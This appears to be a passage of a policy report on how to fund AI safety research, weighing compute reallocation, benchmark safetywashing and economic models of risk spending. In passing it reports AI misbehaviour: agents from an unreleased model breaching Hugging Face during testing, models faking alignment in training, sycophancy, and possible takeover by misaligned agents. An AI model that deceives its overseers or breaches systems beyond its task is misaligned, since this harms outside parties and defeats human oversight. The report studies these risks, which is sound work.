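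Casper and Mindermann also identify problems where more research is not the main need. They consider the science of keeping child abuse images out of AI systems comparatively mature, and see standards and adoption as the obstacles. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For such problems, additional funding may do more good if it is spent on putting known methods into practice, an option that a ranking of research areas leaves out.

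Open Philanthropy (2025), now called Coefficient Giving, published a list of research areas to fund. O'Brien and colleagues report that it planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas, an average of just under $2 million each. Open Philanthropy starred some of them, presumably as higher priorities, including control evaluations, experiments on models that fake good behaviour during training, and practical applications of interpretability. It did not star the search for features inside models or the study of small "toy" models.

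Much of the funder's list matches the survey, which also favoured control and applied interpretability over feature analysis. This agreement only modestly supports either list, because the funder's staff and the survey respondents belong to the same small research community. The funder's list includes very little on protecting weights or data centres, which makes sense for grants of this size.

### What limits the use of extra money

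AI safety may soon have far more money than these lists assumed. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. Giving 5% of that to AI safety over ten years would provide $560 million a year. Many employees also hope to donate, but they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

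Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. Each would then be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. If grants averaged about $600,000, roughly the Alignment Project's average, each grantmaker would have to make one every week or two. This workload gives grantmakers a reason to prefer a few very large grants to many small ones, regardless of which are better.

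*Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that much of the new money could take years to reach projects. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it is not an independent source on this problem. But Coefficient Giving has gone beyond reading applications, which suggests the problem is real. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes a plan to hire recruiters to find people to start missing organisations, and offers $5,000 for a successful referral.

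Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share advice, tries to increase the number of grantmakers by paying them. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors let them direct, or $200,000 for directing $10 million. This may attract good people, but it also rewards evaluators for telling donors what they want to hear. The platform splits the cost of a project among all the donors who want it, in proportion to how much each is giving, which reduces the temptation to wait for someone else to pay.

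More grantmakers would not help much without good projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a staff shortage had held back its grants, but that it had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. However, the Alignment Project turned down more than nine in ten applicants, and five respondents to the 2025 survey named a lack of money for top talent as the main obstacle to testing for dangerous abilities. Both accounts can be true if many people want to do safety research but few have the experience to lead it. In that case, money can help by paying for training and better salaries, but only after a delay.

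Compute is the easiest of these limits to remove with money, and access to closed models is the hardest. To improve access, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments offer tax incentives to companies that submit their models to independent evaluation, which could achieve more than spending the same amount on research grants.

Suppose, in the logarithmic example, that interpretability can use only £4 million of the £60 million because it lacks access and researchers. The other £56 million should go to controllability and security in the ratio 3 to 2, or £33.6 million and £22.4 million. The next £1 million of interpretability work, if it were possible, would do about two and a half times as much good as £1 million in either of those fields, so the funder should be willing to spend up to about £1.4 million on training or negotiating access to make that work possible.

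These delays are riskier when the money is still in AI shares. At an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026, Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. At 10%, a donor who waited two years would lose 8% on average, before counting any gains. The average understates the problem, because a crash could leave newly hired researchers without salaries. Another suggestion was that money for AI safety would matter less if AI progress had stalled. That is plausible, but a team halfway through a five-year project would still need funding. Donors can avoid most of this risk by selling shares as soon as they are allowed to and holding the proceeds in safer assets until good projects are ready.

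## Arguments for and against moving resources from capability work to safety

A frontier company that moves money or compute from capability research to safety research develops stronger models more slowly and, if the safety research succeeds, makes its models safer.

Moving resources from capability work to safety can increase safety work by a much larger proportion than it reduces capability work. In Gan's illustrative split, a company spends 50% of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety research. Moving five percentage points to safety would double the compute for safety research and cut the compute for capability research by a tenth. Someone who values capability research highly could still support the move if the extra safety research would achieve a lot.

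### Harm that falls on other people

As in the earlier example of stolen weights, a company has a financial reason to prevent only the harm it would bear itself. In the Hugging Face breach, much of the harm fell on a company that had no say in OpenAI's precautions.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the same pattern in older industries. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines competed by neglecting safety while others bore the consequences. They argue that such races end once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

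They also point out that careless companies can lose in the market, which is the best reply to the argument. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the self-driving car industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But this was partly because of regulators, since a company with a poor safety record risked losing its licence.

It is also easy to see which company's car crashed. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where people struggle to trace harm to a particular product and companies have arguably neglected safety. AI can cause harm that is easy or hard to trace. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer knows whom to blame, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker.

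Very large harms are also a problem, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company worth $50 billion that risked causing $500 billion of damage would have no financial reason to care about 90% of it, even if courts held it fully liable. The argument from harm to outsiders is therefore strong for huge or untraceable harms and much weaker for ordinary product failures.

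### Findings that rivals can use for free

Suppose a method for detecting hidden aims would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of five companies. It would be worth $100 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone, because that company would lose $30 million.

AI companies could split the cost of safety research. If each paid $10 million, each would double its money, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already back the Alignment Project together. A company may also want its rivals to use its findings, because one company's accident can bring public anger and new rules for all of them. That makes sharing more attractive, but the company still does not get the full benefit of its research.

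The argument applies best to work that others can easily copy, such as a paper on debate or a detector for poisoned data, and hardly at all to repairs to a company's own network. It therefore supports joint or public funding of research that companies will publish more strongly than it supports a rule that each company should spend more on itself.

### Competition between companies

Competition can keep safety budgets low even when every company would prefer higher ones. In this invented example, two companies can each spend 5% or 15% of their research budget on safety. The table gives one company's profit:

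| | Rival spends 5% | Rival spends 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends 5% | 10 | 14 |
| Company spends 15% | 7 | 12 |

The company earns more by spending 5% than 15%, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both spend 5% and each earns 10, although each would earn 12 if both spent 15%. A common rule would solve this problem. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and notes that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

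A critic can dispute the 7 in the table. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A company that avoided such setbacks by working more carefully would lose less than the table assumes, and might even gain. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for an agreement, though such a short delay is little evidence of what a long one would do.

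Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggests another motive for slowing down. The leading companies may sincerely want a slower pace, but it would also give them time to deal with imbalances that fast model progress has created. An agreement among them to slow down could therefore protect their profits as well as the public, so outsiders have good reason to check whether companies that slow down spend more on safety.

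### Work that takes time

If each of eight experiments takes three months and depends on the result of the one before, the series takes two years on any budget. Chip design and secure data centres have similar delays. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent improving alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The extra time would also give the public longer to decide how to use the technology.

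On the other hand, later researchers will have better tools. If AI systems can soon do a year's research in a week, a pound saved today might buy far more research later. This is plausible for work whose results are easy to check, but less so for open-ended research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers frontier agents produced in their first tests.

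AI could harm safety by speeding up capability research before safety research, because capability researchers can often measure success with a test score, while safety researchers may have to judge whether a good score is misleading. This strengthens the case for starting the slow parts of safety research now, but not for rushing to pay for work that AI will soon do cheaply.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that one plan to move compute out of capability research would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to put stronger policies in place.

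### The cost of delay

Delay could also lead to more deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes about a father who died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure.

Suppose AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a policy delayed this by one year. The delay would result in 10 million additional deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone alive would cause about 8 billion. Counting only these deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points. A delay that didn't reduce the risk would not be justified, even if the risk were 10%.

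Nobody can measure such a reduction well. Narayanan and Kapoor object to these calculations because there are no comparable past events or precise models from which to estimate the probabilities. They also point out that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost through restrictions. The calculation can therefore help show what the two sides disagree about, but it cannot settle the matter.

However, a year's delay in AI research would not necessarily delay cures by a year, because clinical trials also take years. Kapoor and colleagues want more work on making drug testing faster. If a year's delay in capability research delayed cures by only three months, the threshold in the example would fall to about 0.03 percentage points. Economic benefits also depend on how quickly people adopt a technology. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up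 clearly in productivity statistics.

Companies can also keep selling their existing models while they do more safety research, so most of today's benefits would continue. The main loss would be that future improvements arrived later, which would be too late for some patients.

### The risk of falling behind China

In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that slowing down could give China a permanent advantage. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, says in the column that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, but a lost lead in AI might be "never recoverable" because better AI helps to build still better AI. Anduril sells AI-driven military systems and has an interest in this view, but the mechanism is plausible.

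Parrack assumes that "pacing" is good for safety and asks whether the US can do it without losing its advantage over China. Pacing means running capability research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell and use AI. Parrack argues that the US can do this because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a research lead of a few months.

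A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. These numbers fit a simple rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.9. If both companies start by giving the same share of compute to research, the rule implies:

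| US company's research compute, as a multiple of its Chinese rival's | Research speed, as a multiple of the rival's | Share of its research compute freed for other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 71% |

By the same rule, a company that cut capability compute by a tenth to double its safety research would slow down by about 5%. A two-year project would take five or six weeks longer, which is no worse than the setbacks OpenAI has already had.

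The US could also run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute left over (8.5 units to 0.5). Pacing would also give US companies time to protect their models from theft. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate or steal.

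Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute when US companies cannot. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and that China for now has enough chips to match the largest US training runs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) agrees that China can supply a few priority projects, but predicts that its smaller total compute will limit how widely it can use AI.

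This objection is serious because one leading US company may have only slightly more compute than all of China. If the US has nine times China's compute, China has at most a tenth of the world's total, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. If China pooled all its compute for research, that company would lose much of its research advantage, though the US would keep its advantage in using AI. China is unlikely to do this, because it would have to stop serving customers. A US government that wanted to slow its companies would still be wise to prepare a legal way for them to combine their efforts.

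The second objection is that export controls on chips might fail. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says enforcement is leaky and predicts that controls alone will largely fail. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates it at roughly seven to one. Parrack's argument would still hold at that ratio. But if the gap between leading companies fell from 3.5 times to 1.5 times, a US company could give up only a third of its research compute before its research became slower than its rival's.

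The third is that the US might lose its lead by accident. Wang estimates the lead at six to nine months. A six-month lead would last 30 months if US research ran at 80% of China's speed, but only six months if US research stopped. A mild slowdown therefore leaves time to change course, if the US can tell how fast China is moving and China does not suddenly accelerate.

The value of a small lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. A plan that preserves American superiority may not appeal to China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that would keep it permanently in second place.

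Rivalry with China is a strong argument against the US alone stopping all capability work for a long time, but a weak one against moving a tenth of capability compute to safety.

### Waiting for stronger models

Researchers cannot study some problems until models are capable enough to have them. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 for this reason. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

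Amodei no longer thinks this is a reason to wait, because current models offer an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. The evidence supports his view, since OpenAI alone has published 19 cases of misbehaviour and nobody appears to have examined the internals of the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

The argument that safety researchers should wait for stronger models could justify waiting forever, because the next model will probably always be more informative than the current one. A better test is whether researchers have run out of useful experiments on the models they have. In 2026 they have not, and another year with these models would probably teach them more than a stronger model they had no time to study.

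### Spending on resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to limit the harm when AI fails or someone misuses it. They argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email could be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password, so email filters and browser protections are better defences than a model that refuses to write it. Many of these defences would also work against a misaligned model.

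They divide resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting democratic foundations such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency and technical expertise in government
- measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- promoting competition and wide access to AI, including through open models

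Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the last group could make a superintelligent system harder to control. That group also conflicts with security research, since a company cannot protect weights it has given away. The first three groups fit well with safety research, and the second includes some safety research.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and see alignment as only one of many defences. If they are right, a government might do more good by paying volunteers to repair widely used software than by funding another alignment project. But a frontier company cannot easily use its chips to strengthen the free press. The argument therefore matters most for public and philanthropic money, and it gives companies no reason to keep their own money in capability research.

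The Hugging Face breach weakens one premise of the case for relying on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mainly from the use of AI, not its development, and thought that organisations would catch unreliable systems in minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. In the breach, an unreleased model harmed an outside organisation while its developer was still testing it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, also disputes their claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. But the breach does support the call for better defences, because a more secure Hugging Face would have suffered less harm regardless of why the agents breached it.

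### The dispute over human feedback

Safety research can also speed up capability progress. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for answers like the ones they preferred. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down, and companies then used it to build chatbots. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

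*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out both sides of the dispute over training models on human preferences. Supporters distinguish what a system can do from how well people can direct it, and argue that a capable system that misreads its instructions is dangerous. Critics answer that people prefer cleverer assistants, so training on their preferences makes models cleverer. They add that the preferences companies collect are mostly about business tasks such as writing code and summarising documents.

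Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment methods with reducing harmful and biased outputs and also call them "instrumental" in the commercial use of language models. This commercial role shows that a safety method can bring in customers and investment, and that money and demand may speed up progress more than the technical idea itself. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without training on human feedback, so it is impossible to tell from the history whether the method did more good than harm.

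### Testing the tests

"Safetywashing" is Ren and colleagues' word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They investigated whether common safety benchmarks make this easy, in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
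2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models, and called the result each model's capabilities score. It captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, using Spearman correlation. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones about 0% and reversed ones −100%.

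For *n* models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, *S* is 2 and the correlation is 80%.

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In these results, a higher score on a safety benchmark always means a safer model:

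| Safety benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
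| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacking knowledge that could help with weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, so a company could improve its results on these by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The benchmarks on which more capable models scored worse matter more for choosing what to fund, because they identify problems that may get worse as models improve. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that will remain as models scale, rather than those that scale will probably solve.

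The study does not measure spillovers directly. A high correlation shows that more capable models get better safety scores, not that safety research makes models more capable. To test that, researchers would have to apply a safety method to one model and measure its capabilities before and after.

The results for oversight also need careful interpretation. Researchers use hard questions to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, not to measure the model's own score. Ren and colleagues reply that many methods developed this way are just new ways to improve question answering. Their study left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

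Later studies support the warning but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with rankings on other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception to the overall pattern. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

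How closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on which score is used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work. Its main score correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

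A benchmark that does not track capability is not necessarily a good measure of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that, apart from the jailbreak tests, many of the benchmarks unrelated to capability were also barely related to one another. A benchmark's low correlation with capability therefore can't show that a model is safe in general.

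Researchers can design tests that separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so a company could not raise its honesty score just by using more training compute.

### When spillovers defeat the case for safety spending

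Spillovers from safety research into capabilities matter less when a company moves existing money out of capability research than when a donor adds new money. Suppose £1 million of capability research produces 10 units of capability progress, and £1 million of safety research produces 3 as a side effect. A company that moves £1 million from capability research to safety research reduces its capability progress by 7 units, while a donor who gives a new £1 million to safety research increases capability progress by 3.

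For the donor, spillovers defeat the case if those 3 units do more harm than the safety research does good, and otherwise only weaken it. The harm also depends on how soon others would have made the same discovery. A safety project that publishes an idea six months before capability researchers would have found it is responsible only for six months of extra progress.

The move would slow the company's capability progress unless the spillover reached 10 units, and even then the safety benefit could justify the move. The bigger danger is that the safety research could win enough customers for the company to add £700,000 to its capability budget, which would produce another 7 units and cancel the slowdown. A limit on total capability spending would prevent this, but a promise to spend more on safety would not.

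Some kinds of safety research spill over into capability work more than others. Securing model weights does little to make a model more capable, while training it to follow instructions makes it much easier to sell. Interpretability falls between the two, since some of its findings have helped people design new models. Before funding a method that is likely to have a large spillover, a donor could ask for the same model's safety and capability to be tested with and without the method.

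## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

To work out how much to spend on safety, an economist needs to know how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much each extra dollar would reduce the risk. Charles Jones of Stanford has modelled how much of its income a country should spend on reducing AI risk, and Li Gan of Texas A&M has modelled how a frontier company should divide its compute.

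### The price of a 1% risk

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, based on how much money people will give up to avoid small risks of death. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that this is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5 to 10% of income a year.

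Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. AI researchers' median estimates of the existential risk from AI are far higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. Jones doesn't claim that 4% of GDP was the right amount to give up.

This calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without longtermism, the view that effects on distant generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They add that democratic governments could not base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

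At the same valuation of $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $1 billion programme is worth its cost to them if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 3.4 million. If the $764 million of itemised AI safety grants since 2005 lowered that chance by one in a million, it was worth more than four times its cost. These are small reductions, but nobody can measure whether the grants achieved them.

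### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person decides how much to spend on reducing the risk over a period of *T* years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. They choose spending *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*

Here *c* is the income left to consume, *u* is the satisfaction it brings, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life and *β* discounts the future. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar of spending removes just enough risk to make up for the lost consumption. Risk falls with spending as follows:

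*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αx*)

The risk is *δ*₀ without any spending. Spending can remove at most a share *φ* of it, and *α* measures how effective that spending is. Since *α* is hard to picture, Jones sets it by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

His baseline answer is half. He also assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, and a period of ten years. The next table gives his results when he changes one assumption at a time:

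| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

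Optimal spending on safety is below the baseline when methods are very weak, because the money achieves little, and when they are very strong, because the country needs less money to remove most of the removable risk.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 400 times the total of the itemised grants from the past two decades.

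### A problem with the percentages

These percentages look too high by Jones's own valuation of a life. In the baseline, each person pays 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years, or about $134,000, to reduce their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption (about 180) but spending as a share of ten years' income. The model therefore seems to count a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year.

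Measuring both in years makes the value of life ten times smaller relative to the cost. Optimal spending in the baseline is then zero, and it becomes positive only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. If the risk is 5%, the lower of the researchers' median estimates, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 1% but one future generation also counts, it is a little under 3%.

The basic argument still holds, because preventing a catastrophe that kills everyone is worth a great deal. But the model no longer shows that a 1% risk justifies spending 1% of GDP. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, the first $1 billion would cut the risk by about one in 9 million, well short of the one in 3.4 million needed to break even.

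Jones sets the effectiveness of safety spending by imagining a country that spends its whole GDP on it. Such a country would soon run out of good projects, so the first billion could easily be much more effective than this suggests. A funder choosing among projects today would do better to estimate what each can achieve. The model is therefore more useful as an argument for taking the risk seriously than as a guide to how much to spend.

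### Speed and safety

Jones takes AI progress as given. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner study whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. They distinguish "state risk", which comes from having a dangerous technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing it.

Faster progress can reduce state risk, which is the risk that builds up the longer a stage of technology lasts. If a stage carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, passing through it in 50 years instead of 100 cuts the total risk from about 9.5% to 4.9%. Staying at that stage forever would make a catastrophe certain eventually.

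By contrast, if transition risk is a fixed risk from each new invention, as in Russian roulette, developing the same inventions faster doesn't change the total risk. But if developing several at once adds to the danger, going slower is safer.

As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Annual existential risk can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

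Aschenbrenner proposed an earlier version of this model in 2020. According to *Summary*, an account of the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism, his main objection is that the model made risk depend on consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology and on how strictly society regulates it, and its authors think it withstands the criticism. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

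These results are a weak argument against moving compute from capability research to safety. They concern speeding up all technology together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back dangerous technologies while promoting protective ones may reduce risk more. They also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger. Growing wealth may make a society more careful over decades, but it can hardly do so in the 18 months that Gan's model covers.

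### Gan's three uses of compute

Gan models the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed it lasts 18 months, with compute split as before: 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI. The chance of one in a given month depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving and how much the company knows about safety:

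monthly risk = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Gan calls transition risk "step risk" and uses *S* for the stock of safety knowledge. Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves the risk at every later date. In the baseline, half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated compute and can come, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up total learning by only about a fifth.

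A regulator chooses the split that minimises the risk, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of capability may arrive more than a year late.

The value of customers' services also grows with the square root of their compute, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces that value by 11.5% (√(35.2/45) is about 0.885). The freed compute is enough to raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8%.

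### Who should give up the compute

The compute for safety can come from customers, who then get less service during the 18 months, though every new model still arrives on time. If it comes from capability research instead, each percentage point moved delays the finish by about 0.11 months, or three days, starting from the split that gives safety 14.8%.

The delay gives the company longer to learn before it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also means the company spends longer in that stage. In Gan's baseline the extra learning matters more, so a point taken from research reduces the risk 25% more than a point taken from customers.

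But delay also keeps compute from customers. Once the company has finished, it no longer needs compute for capability research and can give it to them. If customers can use it straight away, they lose a lot with every month of delay. If they can't, they lose only the better quality of the later models.

| | Risk reduction per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Risk reduction per unit of lost service, if research pays |
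|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed compute | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the finish. If customers can use more than that, they should give up the compute now. If they can use less, capability research should also give some up.

This threshold changes easily with the assumptions. If research starts with more than about 64% of compute instead of 50%, losing a percentage point delays it less, and the compute for safety should come from research regardless of how much customers can use later. The earlier figure of at least 73%, from one company's 2026 accounts, suggests that research does start above 64%, although that figure includes free users and the company's internal use. The compute should also come from research if extra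 compute quickly becomes less valuable to customers, which is how Gan interprets short-run evidence on prices. The best real-world evidence therefore supports slowing capability research, even though the baseline supports taking compute from customers.

### What the extra compute buys

If the company holds the larger safety share constant, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it does more of the safety work early, the chance falls to 51%. The best schedule starts with more than a third of all compute going to safety and returns to 5% by the time the company is halfway to the final level of capability. Early safety work takes less away from customers because the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them, and the resulting knowledge reduces risk at every later stage.

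Gan also reports a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, for people who think 75% is too pessimistic. This is essentially the same result on a different scale. That chance is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the monthly risks, and the policy cuts *H* by almost half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

At this budget, timing matters much more than who pays. Doing the safety work early lowers the risk by about 7 percentage points, while also allowing cuts to research lowers it by less than one more. Who pays becomes important when customers can give up more:

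| Services customers may lose | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if research may also pay and customers can use all freed compute | Risk if research may also pay and customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

### Measured and assumed inputs

Both models combine a few measurements with judgements about the quantities that matter most:

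| Model | Input | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | $10 million a life | US government practice |
| Jones | GDP and consumption per person | Official statistics |
| Jones | 1% risk, half of it removable | Assumption, varied widely |
| Jones | Effectiveness of spending | Assumption |
| Gan | Compute doubles every six months | Assumption that matches Anthropic's spending growth to mid-2026 |
| Gan | Starting split of 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumption, with partial evidence from Anthropic |
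| Gan | 75% risk over 18 months | Judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Gan | Effectiveness of safety research | Fitted to another of the group's judgements |

The last input largely determines Gan's main result. The AI Futures Project thought that a more careful approach would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. With that estimate, his early-safety policy lowers the risk to 51%. The policy would lower it to 58% if the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, and to 43% if the pause lowered it to 30%. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore reflects one group's expectations and is not evidence that safety research works.

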